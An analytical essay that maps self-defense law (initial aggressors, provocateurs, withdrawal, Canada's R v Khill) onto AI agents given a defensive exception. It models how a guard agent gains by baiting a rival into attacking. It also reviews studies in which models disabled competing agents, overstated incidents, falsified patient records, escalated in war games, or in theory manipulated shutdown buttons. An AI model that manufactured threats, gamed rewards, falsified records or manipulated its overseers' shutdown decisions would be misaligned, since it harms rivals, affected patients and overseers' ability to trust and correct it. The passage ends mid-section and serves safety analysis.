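# Provocation and initial-aggressor rules for AI that could manufacture threats

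## Self-defense and the people who cause the attack

Self-defense is the use of force against a person to stop their unlawful attack. Killing and injuring people are among the clearest wrongs, and self-defense is the best-known exception to the ban on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), morality and law broadly agree that it is permissible, and only strict pacifists reject it.

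Under criminal law, a person who starts a fight, or who goads someone into attacking as an excuse to hurt them, may lose the right to self-defense, or may keep it but be held liable for causing the fight. Lawyers have long worked on this problem without great success. *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (Robinson, 1985) surveyed American statutes and judged the law inconsistent and frequently irrational.

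Some researchers propose building AI systems under a similar rule that forbids them to harm or intrude on others except in defense. An AI under that rule could gain permission to use force by causing an attack.

### The ordinary elements

Most of the vocabulary here comes from American law, whose details vary by state. A common reference point is the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute drafted in 1962 and that many states have copied in part. Under the text reproduced in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code section 3.04*, force is justifiable when the actor believes it is "immediately necessary" to protect himself against another person's "unlawful force" on the present occasion. Lawyers usually divide this rule into four elements.

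The attack has to be unlawful. A police officer who uses necessary force to make a valid arrest acts lawfully, so a suspect who punches the officer cannot plead self-defense.

The attack also has to be imminent, meaning under way or about to begin. A textbook from Saylor Academy gives an example in which Vinny threatens to hire someone to kill Fiona unless she pays him the $1,000 she owes. Fiona pulls out a gun and shoots him. She cannot claim self-defense, because Vinny threatened a future harm and she had plenty of time to call the police. According to the encyclopedia article *Justification*, the requirement is meant to keep people from using self-defense as a cover for revenge or to strike first at a threat that is still latent.

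Defensive force is necessary only if nothing milder would have stopped the attack. For example, Sue draws a knife in a park and advances on Sandy, who also has a knife. In states that impose a duty to retreat, Sandy must get away if she can do so safely. Most states have dropped that duty and let her stand her ground, so they apply a weaker test of necessity.

Proportionality limits how much force the defender may use. The Model Penal Code allows deadly force only against death, serious bodily harm, kidnapping or forced sex. If Patty slaps Paige and Paige tries to stab her with a carving knife, Paige has used disproportionate force, even though Patty struck first.

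Saylor Academy also lists a requirement that the attack be unprovoked, "with exceptions". That requirement does much more work than its short wording suggests.

### One bar fight with three beginnings

Tom throws a punch at Ray in a bar, and Ray hits back and breaks Tom's jaw. Even if Ray could not have escaped and used no more force than he needed, whether he can claim self-defense depends on what happened earlier in the evening.

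In the first version, Ray threw a punch before Tom did. Ray is the *initial aggressor*, the party who first uses or threatens unlawful force. Tom's punch was therefore lawful self-defense, so Ray's claim fails on the first element, though an initial aggressor can regain the right to self-defense in some circumstances.

In the second version, Ray never touches Tom. Ray has wanted to hurt Tom for months and knows that Tom cannot bear any mention of his dead brother. He makes a joke about the brother with his fists half raised. Ray is an *intentional provoker*, someone who provokes an attack to have an excuse to injure the attacker. Tom, the party who is provoked and attacks, is the *respondent*. A cruel joke does not entitle anyone to throw a punch, so Tom's attack is unlawful. It is also imminent, and Ray's reply is necessary and proportionate, so all four elements of self-defense are present.

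So denying Ray his defense requires a separate rule, which many states have. Robinson quotes Georgia's, which removes the defense from a person who provokes force with the intent to use it "as an excuse to inflict bodily harm". The Model Penal Code's rule is narrower. It bars only deadly force, and only where the actor provoked the attack in the same encounter with the purpose of causing death or serious bodily injury.

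The difference between the first two versions is central to Ferzan's account in *Provocateurs* (2013). Both the initial aggressor and the provocateur lose the right to defend themselves, but only the initial aggressor's conduct makes it permissible for the other party to respond with force. The provocateur's loss of the right is harder to explain because the person attacking him is also acting wrongly.

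In the third version, Ray plays a song on the jukebox that was also played at the brother's funeral. Ray has no way of knowing this, but Tom attacks him over it. Ray caused the attack in the plainest sense, because it would not have happened without the song, but hardly anyone would conclude that he must let Tom hit him.

Some statutes, read literally, produce that result anyway. Robinson found several that deny the defense to anyone who "provoked" the other's force, without mentioning what the actor meant or knew. Under such a statute, he notes, a man whose choice of house paint so upsets a neighbor that the neighbor attacks him may not defend himself. Courts tend to be more sensible. In 1963 the Arizona Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had argued over a dice game in a clubroom, then later returned and killed the other player. The court held that an act forfeits self-defense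 only if it is "willingly and knowingly calculated to lead to conflict". Such rulings did little to reassure Robinson. If a court has to supply the missing condition, the drafters have left out the hard part of the rule. That criticism applies at least as strongly to a rule for an AI agent that may act thousands of times before any court reviews it.

### Two moments, two kinds of defense

Writers on these cases distinguish the *provoking act* at t1 (Ray's joke) from the *defensive act* at t2 (the blow that breaks Tom's jaw). Tom's attack comes in between.

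The labels are useful because often no single verdict fits the whole episode, and each act has to be judged separately. Alexander (2011), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, imagines Alice, who despises Ben and wants to flood his farm. At t1 she dynamites a dam upriver, which releases water that threatens a whole town. At t2 she opens a valve that diverts the river onto Ben's farm. Blowing up the dam was seriously wrong, but opening the valve is right, and arguably she has a duty to do it because she endangered the town.

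The notation does not settle which moment should count, however. In *Intoxicants and Culpability*, Husak uses it for offenders who get drunk at t1 and commit the offense at t2. He argues that, with a small caveat, we need only t2 to judge their culpability.

Alice's valve also illustrates what lawyers mean by a *justification*. The *Justification* article sets out three questions in order: whether the act violated a norm of the criminal law; if so, whether the violation was unlawful or the actor had a justification; and, if it was unlawful, whether the actor is personally accountable or has an *excuse*. An actor who claims a justification maintains that the act was right in the circumstances, while one who claims an excuse concedes that it was wrong but denies being to blame for it. Insanity is the standard example of an excuse. The distinction affects what other people at the scene may do.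 A person may fight off an insane attacker, whose attack is unlawful even though he has an excuse, but not an officer making a valid arrest.

Self-defense against a real attacker is normally a justification. A *defensive exception* permits an AI to use otherwise forbidden force when a specified threat exists. It is, in effect, also a justification, because the designer who writes it declares the force acceptable in advance.

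Two Latin terms describe acts that lawyers trace to an earlier act by the same person. An *actio libera in causa* ("free in its cause") is an act committed without freedom or responsibility that follows from an earlier free act, such as drinking oneself senseless in order to kill. Dimock (2013), in *Actio Libera in Causa*, takes the vocabulary from Pufendorf and other Enlightenment jurists. An *actio illicita in causa* ("unlawful in its cause") is a justified act that follows from an earlier wrongful one, as with Alice. Authors vary in how they use both terms.

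### Four states of mind

The three versions of the bar fight differ partly in what Ray had in mind, and the Model Penal Code has a scale for that. UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* reproduces the definitions. Applied to a result, in this case Tom's attack, they come out as follows, from most to least blameworthy:

- Ray acts *purposely* if it is his "conscious object" to cause the attack. He tells the joke so that Tom will swing.
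- He acts *knowingly* if he is aware that the attack is practically certain to follow. He would be just as happy if Tom laughed, but he knows that Tom won't.
- He acts *recklessly* if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the attack, and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. He has heard that Tom has a temper and tells the joke anyway.
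- He acts *negligently* if he should be aware of such a risk and is not, and the failure to notice is a gross deviation from reasonable care. Everyone else at the table has seen Tom's face, and Ray has not looked up.

With the jukebox, Ray is not even negligent.

These definitions apply to each element of an offense separately. Ray picked the song on purpose, but he did not purposely bring about the punch. Any question about whether someone provoked "intentionally" must therefore specify whether he intended the remark, the attack, or the injury he would then inflict. A person can make the remark purposely, be reckless about the attack, and give no thought to the injury.

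Under the code, a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose, unless the condition "negatives the harm or evil" that the offense is meant to prevent. Ray may intend to break Tom's jaw only if Tom swings first. On one reading, Ray lacks the required purpose, because assault law isn't meant to prevent injuries inflicted in lawful self-defense. On another, he still has that purpose, because he is trying to make Tom swing. The provision's wording doesn't settle which reading is correct, and much of the dispute about provokers is over that question.

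### An AI that may not cross boundaries

One proposal is to design AI systems to respect boundaries instead of teaching them the whole of human values. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, presented boundaries as a concept missing from utility theory, the standard mathematics of preference and choice. Critch later defined a boundary as an "approximate causal separation of regions" in physical space or an abstract space such as cyberspace (quoted in Chipmonk, 2023). Examples are a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local network and a national border.

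A *boundary-constrained agent* is an AI barred from intruding on others' bodies, property or systems unless an exception applies. Such a rule is appealing because it requires specifying much less than a full theory of the good would. It also leaves some goods out. The post *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* gives clean air and clean water as examples of goods that would probably need their own specifications.

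The flat ban is weak because other parties may not observe it. Suppose an AI looks after a company's network, and another program breaks in and starts deleting files. Stopping the intruder may mean shutting down a process on somebody else's machine. Under the ban, the AI has to let the deletions continue, and anyone who knows about the ban can exploit it.

Some proposals also give the AI a protective job from the start. The *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes a January 2023 comment by the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad), who wrote that his favorite target for an AI was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which he considered far less ambitious than "human values". An agent usually has to act to defend boundaries, whereas it can respect them by doing nothing. A critic in the discussion of *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*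 objected that it is easy to find cases where intruding on someone's boundaries is ethical and holding back would be highly unethical. The critic doubted that any single rule could handle these cases. A less pessimistic designer will write an exception, and defense against an attack is the natural one to start with because human law already has it.

### Invented attacks and real ones

An agent can wrongly invoke a defensive exception when there is no attack. It might fabricate a threat by writing a false intrusion into its log, then strike at the supposed intruder. It might also make an honest mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which Homeowner has seen on the news that a murderer has escaped from the local prison, and she takes aim at a man on her doorstep. He is the murderer's innocent twin and only wants to use the phone.

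Better evidence, such as cameras or logs that the agent cannot edit, helps with both failures, as does tighter drafting. The Model Penal Code bases the defense on what the actor believes. The *Justification* article prefers the stricter West German approach, because even a reasonable belief does not seem to create a right to injure an innocent person. On that view, Homeowner has at most an excuse. Designers could likewise write the exception so that it applies only when somebody is actually attacking.

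None of that covers a *manufactured threat*, a real attack that an agent brings about so that a defensive exception will apply to the agent. In Alexander's example, Bertha uses deception to bring about such an attack. She sends Ben a letter saying that she will kill him the first time she sees him. When they meet, Ben believes he is in mortal danger and draws a gun, as she hoped he would. Bertha is much faster and kills him before he can shoot. Her letter was a hoax, but Ben's attack was real, and she might well have died if she had been slower.

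Perfect footage of the encounter would show a man reaching for his gun and a woman shooting him to save her life. Footage of Ray would also appear to show self-defense if the camera over the bar had no microphone. An investigator would have to go back to t1 and find the letter to learn whether Bertha arranged the attack.

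## Why a defensive exception can reward causing an attack

Bertha wanted Ben dead before she wrote her letter, but an AI agent could do what she did without wanting anyone dead, because a defensive exception can reward it for being attacked. A small example with invented numbers shows how.

### The guard and its rival

A guard agent looks after a company's servers. Another firm's program, the rival, runs on the same network and competes for the same machines. The guard is a boundary-constrained agent with a defensive exception. It may not touch the rival's processes unless the rival attacks, and then it may use force, which here means permanently disabling the rival. In this example, nothing milder would stop an attack, so the force is necessary.

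At t1 the guard can stay neutral or provoke the rival. Staying neutral doesn't itself change the guard's payoff, while provoking lowers it by 1. The guard might provoke by repeatedly taking the last free slot on a shared processor just before the rival needs it. The network's rules leave the slots open to anyone, so this breaks no boundary. The chance of an attack is 0.05 if the guard stays neutral and 0.60 if it provokes. An attack lowers the guard's payoff by 20 if it responds with force and by 50 if it doesn't. Disabling the rival raises the guard's payoff by 100, because the guard then has the network to itself.

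The easiest way to solve this is to start at t2. Once an attack is under way, force leaves the guard with 100 − 20 = 80, while holding back leaves it with −50. So it will use force, and an attack is worth 80 to it. That gives the two options at t1 these values:

- Neutrality: 0.05 × 80 = 4
- Provocation: 0.60 × 80 − 1 = 47

The guard gains 43 by provoking, and its conduct at t2 fully satisfies the exception because the attack is real and the guard uses no more force than it needs.

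Provocation makes the guard less safe, because it raises the expected damage from attacks from 1 to 12 (0.60 × 20). The guard's net gain comes entirely from the 100 it gets for shutting the rival down. It could have had that 100 at t1 if the constraint had allowed a shutdown then, and the rival's attack lifts the constraint. Under a flat ban on force, the guard could never get the 100 and would lose 50 in every attack, so it would have good reason to keep the rival calm.

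### When provocation pays

Write G for the gain from disabling the rival, L for the loss from an attack that the guard meets with force, p0 and p1 for the chance of attack without and with provocation, and c for the cost of provoking. Neutrality is then worth p0(G − L) and provocation p1(G − L) − c. Provocation is the better choice when the difference is positive, which means when

(p1 − p0)(G − L) > c

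In the example, the left side is 0.55 × 80 = 44 and the right side is 1, so the numbers would have to change a lot to reverse the result. With everything else fixed, a provocation that raised the chance of attack from 5% to just 6.5% would still produce a net gain. The original provocation would also produce one if disabling the rival were worth 22 instead of 100, but not if it were worth 21.

The model assumes that the guard knows the probabilities, acts only once and faces no punishment afterwards. It also leaves out the harm to the rival. Lawsuits, a bad reputation or retaliation by the rival's owner would raise c or L, and large enough values would remove the incentive. But the guard only takes these consequences into account if its objective includes them.

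If G is smaller than L, being attacked is a net loss, so provoking an attack is never worthwhile. Some designers have written rewards with this property, apparently for unrelated reasons. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes a training environment in which a program called Blue defends a network against an attacker called Red. Blue loses points for every machine Red controls, every hit on the main server and every machine Blue has to restore. Its best possible score is zero, which it gets when Red makes no headway and nothing needs restoring. Blue gets no points for beating Red, so G is zero and baiting Red would be pointless.

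That protection can fail. If Blue could disable Red for the rest of a long episode, the penalties Blue avoided from then on would amount to a positive G, even though the reward function has no term for disabling anyone. Penalties alone remove the incentive only if force can't bring about lasting peace.

Other reward schemes, such as a bonus for each intruder ejected, would directly create an incentive to provoke attacks. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) advises designers to tie rewards to the real goal, a working network with uncompromised machines, and warns that agents may otherwise "game" the task. Provoking intruders to eject them would be a clear example of such gaming.

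### Learning to bait without a plan

So far the guard has calculated its best move. It could also arrive at the same behavior through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favors those that led to higher rewards.

Suppose an untrained guard takes the contested slot at random. In 100 episodes where it takes the slot, the rival attacks about 60 times, for a total reward of 60 × 80 − 100 = 4,700. In 100 episodes where it leaves the slot alone, the rival attacks about five times, for a total of 400. Training will therefore push the guard toward taking the slot. To learn this, the guard doesn't need a grudge against the rival, an understanding of why the rival attacks, or the concept of a pretext. An engineer who searched its logs for a plan might find only that it tends to take processor slots. Ray, by contrast, had a motive that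 a prosecutor could look for. A later section discusses what intent could mean for a policy like this one.

Programs trained to play a video game have learned to bait an opponent into attacking. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that one type of program, a Q-learner, which estimates the value (Q) of each action, consistently found an odd trick against the game's built-in opponent. The program walked to the edge of the stage and let the opponent start a two-part attack. The first blow landed, and the program received a small penalty. The second missed and carried the opponent over the edge, and the program received a large reward.

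In the guard's terms, the program accepted a small L to get a large G. The comparison is limited because the built-in opponent fights in any case and no rule stopped the program from hitting first. The program chose where the attack would happen but probably had little effect on whether it would. Actor-critics, a second type of program, trained on the same game and learned ordinary attacking and counterattacking. So reward training can produce a baiting strategy that nobody asked for, but whether it does depends on the learning method.

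### The shutdown button

AI safety researchers had already encountered this kind of incentive when studying off switches. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked how to build an agent that lets its programmers correct it or turn it off. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent maximizes its normal utility function unless the programmers press the button, in which case it maximizes a different function that rewards shutting down.

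It is hard to decide how much to reward an agent for being shut down. If the reward is too small, the agent will accept a loss to stop its programmers from pressing the shutdown button, perhaps by deceiving them. If the reward is too large, it will accept a loss to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues proved both results and pointed out that, in the second case, an agent that can't reach the button itself might deliberately do harm so that its programmers will press it.

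Written out, the agent gains by causing a press when

δ(s − v) > qχ

Here s is the utility of shutting down, v is the utility of carrying on as normal, δ is the increase in the chance of a press, and χ is the utility lost through the manipulation. The chance that the button stays unpressed despite the manipulation is q, which appears because the agent incurs this loss only if it carries on. Otherwise this is the guard's condition again, which compares a loss with a change in probability times a difference in value. According to *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, the 2015 results follow directly from maximizing expected utility and don't depend on anything peculiar to shutdown. If that's right, they should carry over to any rule that changes an agent's options or payoffs in response to an event the agent can influence.

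Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated the effect with an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to stop petrol-car production, and loses 2 for each one after that. Electric cars earn 1 throughout. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button at the end of the sixth time step, but it can give up a tenth of its output in any step to lobby for an earlier or later press. With these rewards, it lobbied for delay whenever it had any lobbying power.

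Holtman then varied the reward for an electric car built after the press. The agent still lobbied for delay at rewards of 1.5 and below, stopped lobbying at exactly 2.0, and lobbied for an earlier press at 2.5 and above. The simulated agent had perfect foresight, so these runs show which behavior the incentives favor, but not how an actual model would behave.

One might try to make the agent indifferent to the button by compensating it for whatever it loses when the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues examined such a scheme and found that it gave the agent a new incentive to cause presses. In their example, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 from just watching the coin. It can instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the compensation for a press rises to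 10, and the agent expects 10 whichever way the coin falls. An agent without access to the button could commit itself to destructive behavior after every bad outcome, so that the programmers press the button. This is very close to manufacturing a threat, because the programmers would have a real reason to respond, and the agent would have created that reason to benefit from their response.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), which defends building agents that aim to be shut down, argues that the incentive to manipulate humans is not so serious. It also predicts that an agent with access to its own off-button will simply push it. The guard can't trigger its own exception this way, because the attack has to come from the rival. The guard's payoff is also harder to set. Holtman could set the reward after a press to exactly 2.0, but the value of getting rid of a competitor depends on the market or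 network where the guard operates, and its designers may not know that value. An attack also leaves the guard with more freedom to act than before, whereas an agent that shuts down stops acting.

### What AI agents have done in experiments

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether AI agents manufacture threats. Several experiments cover parts of the behavior.

The closest study is Kanchi (2026), *Permitted but Unauthorized*. In the main experiment, two copies of the same language model shared a small pool of machines, and each had to get a software release out before a deadline. Each agent's assignment covered only its own release, but its permissions also let it cancel or restart the other's. Kanchi varied whether the reward depended on beating the other agent, whether a list of possible actions included interfering with the other agent's release, and whether the list stated the effect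 of doing so. The table gives the number of episodes, out of 52, in which an agent interfered.

| Reward | Interfering with the peer | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result only | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result only | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result only | Listed with its effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
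| Competitive | Listed with its effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Under the competitive reward, cutting the peer's score from 100 to 0 was worth 50 points. In 347 of 396 cases of interference, the agents cited the reward formula or their standing relative to the peer in their written reasoning. This supports one part of the guard example, since some models will disable a competitor when they can see the reward for doing so. The newer models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 refused in all 100 of their episodes, mostly on the grounds that interfering would be harmful or unfair. Kanchi cautions that Opus 5.5 may have recognized that it was being tested.

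These agents struck the peer directly, though. The peer never attacked them, and they were under no rule that being attacked would have let them get around. They also interfered only when the option was on a list, apart from one episode in an earlier, smaller run. Provoking a rival requires an agent to plan two moves ahead, and a list of actions is unlikely to include such a plan. So the three models in the table might rarely have thought of provocation unprompted. This is only mildly reassuring, because a reward-trained policy can learn to provoke without thinking of it.

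Kanchi's other environment produced something closer to a pretext. Two agents each handled a security incident and competed for a single escalation slot, which went to the more severe incident. Kanchi added software that blocked each agent from acting on the other's incident, but a few agents still pushed the other out of the slot by overstating the severity of their own incident. Kanchi reports five such cases across 240 episodes with the block in place. In one, the other agent missed its deadline as a result. These were false alarms, like the fake intrusion that an agent might write into its own log. To manufacture a threat, an agent would have had to make its incident more severe.

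Falsified conditions also appear in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 models on 40 workplace tasks where a performance target conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one task, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. MiniMax M2.7 overwrote the lab results of the other 25 so that those patients would pass the screening. A panel of models graded the runs and found intentional violations in none of Claude Opus 4.7's runs and 62.8% of Grok-4.20's. Grok-4.20's rate was still 56.4% when the instructions mentioned the target but didn't order the agent to hit it.

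The agent in the clinical trial case wanted a permission whose condition was not met, so it changed the record. Manufacturing a threat would instead mean changing the facts, and these tasks gave little scope for that because they had no other agents to provoke. When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own runs, seven of the 11 that had committed violations recognized at least 82% of their violations as unethical. A guard might likewise describe provocation as wrong when asked and still provoke an attack.

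### Crisis simulations

War games with language models include rivals that can attack. In the best-known one, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues started the models in a neutral world, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each run had eight "nation agents" choosing among 27 preset actions over 14 simulated days, and all five models escalated early in every scenario, including the neutral one, where nobody had done anything to them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results by Xu and colleagues for 12 newer models.

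Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The models had some of the skills a provoker needs. Claude's announcements matched its actions 84% of the time at low stakes, but at middle levels of escalation it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. It was also the best at forecasting its opponents' moves. The opponents were easy to provoke, and de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, which include threats as well as strikes.

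Even so, Payne records no case of a model provoking an attack to use as a pretext. The closest example is a remark about an opening move that would keep the other side guessing, "potentially causing them to overreact". In another game, Claude exploited an accidental escalation that it hadn't arranged, reasoning that its opponent would think the accident was deliberate and that this might give cover for a real escalation.

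The absence of pretexts is weak evidence of whether models would create them. Payne's models could use any level of force on any turn, whether or not the other side had attacked, so a pretext would have gained them nothing.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), 65% of baseline games between language models ended in war. The share fell to 42.5% when the models could communicate and rose to 100% when the last round was known in advance. Models that respond this strongly to the structure of a game might well respond to a defensive exception too, though none of these games included one.

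*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland. Framing the scenario around coercion raised the rate of escalation from 10.7% to 28.6%. In one game, Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, chose coercive actions and cited legal norms in its written reasons. It justified its own aggression in words, which is easier than provoking the other side into attacking first.

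### An experiment that would test it

A direct test could run the guard example on a simulated network. The rival should be a simple script rather than another model, so that the experimenter knows how likely it is to attack. It would attack in 60% of episodes if the guard has taken the contested slot, and in 5% otherwise. Taking the slot should lower the guard's score by 1, and the slot itself should be useless to the guard, so that it has no innocent reason to take it.

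The experimenter would then separately switch on and off the defensive exception, the reward for the rival's removal, and the effect of taking the slot on the chance of attack. An agent that manufactures threats should take the slot often when all three are on and rarely otherwise. The last switch matters most, because if the guard keeps taking the slot when doing so no longer makes an attack more likely, it may be clumsy or hostile, but it isn't taking the slot to provoke an attack.

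Kanchi's results suggest also varying whether the instructions state the link between the slot and the attacks or leave the agent to discover it from old logs. The experimenter should also train some guards from scratch on rewards alone and count the episodes before they start taking the slot.

If a model never provoked the rival in 52 episodes, the number Kanchi used for each condition, its true rate of provocation could still be as high as about 7%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take nearly 400 episodes per condition, and a guard in real use might face the same choice far more often than that.

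## The initial-aggressor rule: who used force first, and when the right returns

The guard can benefit from a manufactured threat because its exception covers only the attack and the reply, so its earlier conduct doesn't count against it. In many American states, earlier conduct does count, because an initial aggressor loses the right to self-defense, at least for a time. Of the legal rules on provocation, this initial-aggressor rule looks the easiest to program, because a court can mostly apply it by going through the events of a fight in order.

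### The common pattern

In 1985, 13 of the states in Robinson's survey had much the same rule. An initial aggressor lost the defense but could regain it by withdrawing from the fight and making the withdrawal known, while an intentional provoker lost it permanently. Alaska let both regain it.

Robinson infers that the plain initial-aggressor rule doesn't depend on fault, because the statutes deal with the more culpable provoker separately. If so, someone who shoves a stranger loses the defense whether the shove was accidental or angry. Courts can narrow the rule. In 1978, North Carolina's Supreme Court described an aggressor as someone who "aggressively and willingly" enters a fight without legal excuse or provocation.

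The word "unlawful" is also needed because an officer making a valid arrest often uses force first, and a rule based only on timing would make the officer the aggressor.

Under an optional passage in the model instruction in Law of Self Defense's *Criminal Jury Instructions for the District of Columbia*, defendants can't claim self-defense if they knowingly and unnecessarily put themselves in a position where their presence may provoke violence, and consciously disregard a substantial risk that it will. This applies even if they never touched anyone. To apply the passage, a jury has to decide what the defendant knew as well as who moved first.

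### Two ways back

To regain the right to self-defense, an initial aggressor usually has to withdraw in good faith and communicate the withdrawal by words or actions. Stepping back to draw a knife doesn't qualify, and neither does silently deciding to stop. Once the other person knows the fight is over, any further force they use is unnecessary and therefore unlawful, so the former aggressor can defend against it like anyone else.

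Some states also restore the defense when the reply is far more violent than the initial aggression. Under the Florida statute that Robinson cites, people who provoked the force against them may still defend themselves if they reasonably believe they are in danger of death or great bodily harm and have exhausted every reasonable means of escape. Iowa required a "grossly disproportionate" reply and a reasonable belief in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The D.C. instruction in Law of Self Defense is less strict and lets the aggressor use reasonable force in return if the reply involves an "unreasonable amount of force."

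### The rule as a state machine

The UNC School of Government's *self-defense flow chart* breaks North Carolina's version of the rule into yes-or-no questions: whether the defendant was at fault, meaning the aggressor; whether the defendant acted with murderous intent, meaning with deadly force; whether the adversary answered with deadly force; and whether the defendant withdrew and gave notice. The outcomes range from no defensive force, through returning "blow for blow", to deadly force, which one box marks "conditional".

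These questions can serve as the events in a state machine, a device that is always in one of a few states and changes state only when a listed event occurs. Three states are enough for the common pattern:

| State | Event | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled | Uses or threatens unlawful force first | Lost |
| Lost | Withdraws in good faith and gives notice | Regained |
| Lost | Began with non-deadly force, meets deadly force and has no escape (some states) | Regained |
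| Regained | Attacks again | Lost |

Intentional provokers also move from "entitled" to "lost", but in most of these states no later event restores their right. Each person in the fight has a separate status, which determines only whether that person may use defensive force at all. Necessity and proportionality still limit how much.

In the first version of the bar fight, Ray throws the first punch. Both men start out entitled to defend themselves. Ray's punch moves him to "lost", while Tom remains entitled and hits back. If Ray then hits Tom again, he can't claim self-defense, even if Tom's fist was on its way to his face, because Tom's blow was lawful.

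Ray then backs toward the door with his hands open and says he's finished, which moves him to "regained". If Tom hears this, follows him and swings again, Tom is using unlawful force against someone who has stopped. Tom moves to "lost", and Ray may hit him hard enough to stop him. A punch that Tom had already started when Ray spoke doesn't count as an attack on someone who has withdrawn, because Tom didn't yet have notice.

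Suppose instead that Tom answered the first punch by pulling a knife. Under Florida's rule, Ray has to run if the door behind him is open. If Tom is blocking the only door, Ray may use deadly force to save his life. But if Ray had started the fight with a knife, Tom could lawfully respond with his, and Ray could regain the right to defend himself only by withdrawing.

### A push answered with gunfire

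In some states, an initial aggressor did not regain the right to self-defense when the other person responded with excessive force. Robinson gives an example. A man pushes another passenger so that he can board a bus first, and the passenger shoots at him. Because the man who pushed is the initial aggressor, he apparently has no right to defend himself unless he withdraws from the encounter and announces it while under fire. The passenger has no defense either, because nobody may respond to a push by shooting. If the man shot back, both could be convicted.

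Robinson objects that these statutes treat two kinds of unlawful reply differently for no clear reason. They restore the defense when the reply is unnecessary, as it is after a withdrawal, but not when it is disproportionate. The objection seems right. A harsh rule probably does little to discourage pushing, even if a legislature hopes it will, because few people know the rule and the risk of being shot at is already a good reason not to push.

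The Model Penal Code avoids the problem without a special rule for regaining the right to self-defense. In the text that Open Casebook reproduces, the phrase "initial aggressor" appears only in the rules on retreat, where an initial aggressor loses the usual right not to retreat from home or work. Otherwise the code relies on the requirement that the force used against the person be unlawful. Shooting someone over a push is unlawful, so the man at the bus stop may resist. On this approach, the three states are shorthand for whether the other side's force is lawful at that moment.

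### How far back the inquiry goes

The fight discussed so far had an obvious first move. Real quarrels can go on for weeks, so anyone trying to identify the first move has to decide how far back to look.

The Model Penal Code's bar on provokers applies only to provocation "in the same encounter". Without such a limit, a man who tried to start a knife fight with his neighbor last year might have no right to use deadly force if the neighbor attacked him today. But the section doesn't define "encounter", and on the natural reading the bar doesn't apply to Bertha. She wrote her letter well before she met Ben, so the provocation and the killing belong to different encounters. The limit would then also protect anyone else who plans a provocation far enough ahead.

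Canada has no fixed limit on self-defense by initial aggressors. Until 2013, its Criminal Code had separate self-defense rules for different situations, and initial aggressors and provokers had a duty to retreat. Parliament replaced these rules with a single test of whether the act was reasonable. Courts must weigh a list of factors, including the person's "role in the incident".

*R v Khill* was about what "role in the incident" means. According to York University's *Broadening the Scope of Self-defence* (2021), Khill didn't call 911 but quietly approached a truck where Jonathan Styres was bent over inside the cab, and shouted at him to put his hands up. Styres turned, and Khill, who thought Styres had a gun, fired twice and killed him. A court that considered only the last second would see a man who believed he was about to be shot. The jury acquitted Khill, but the judge had not told it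 to consider Khill's role in the incident.

The Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial (*Canada Supreme Court Reports*, 2021). Writing for the majority, Justice Martin interpreted "incident" as an ongoing event that may last "minutes, hours or days". A person's role includes everything relevant that they did or failed to do during that time, even lawful conduct such as hotheadedness or a failure to reassess the situation. According to the Court's *Case in Brief* (2021), five judges took this view, while Justice Moldaver reached the same result but would have counted only conduct that was sufficiently wrongful. Weitz, in *Self Defence in Canada*, reports that the final trial ended in a manslaughter conviction.

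Later courts have used this latitude to consider earlier events. *Keeping Up Is Hard to Do* quotes an appeal about a punch thrown after two men had been removed from a bar. The appellant wanted the court to consider only what happened outside. The judges also considered the confrontations inside the bar, events from two weeks before, and the alleged sexual assaults that had started the conflict.

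This approach would catch Bertha. But people would have to guess in advance whether an act from two months ago still counts. That uncertainty is tolerable for a jury, which looks back on one finished incident, but much less so for a program that has to decide in milliseconds.

### Police shootings

American courts have argued about the time window in lawsuits against police officers. These cases apply the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures, so they don't directly interpret self-defense statutes. But they often involve an officer who creates a dangerous situation and then shoots to get out of it.

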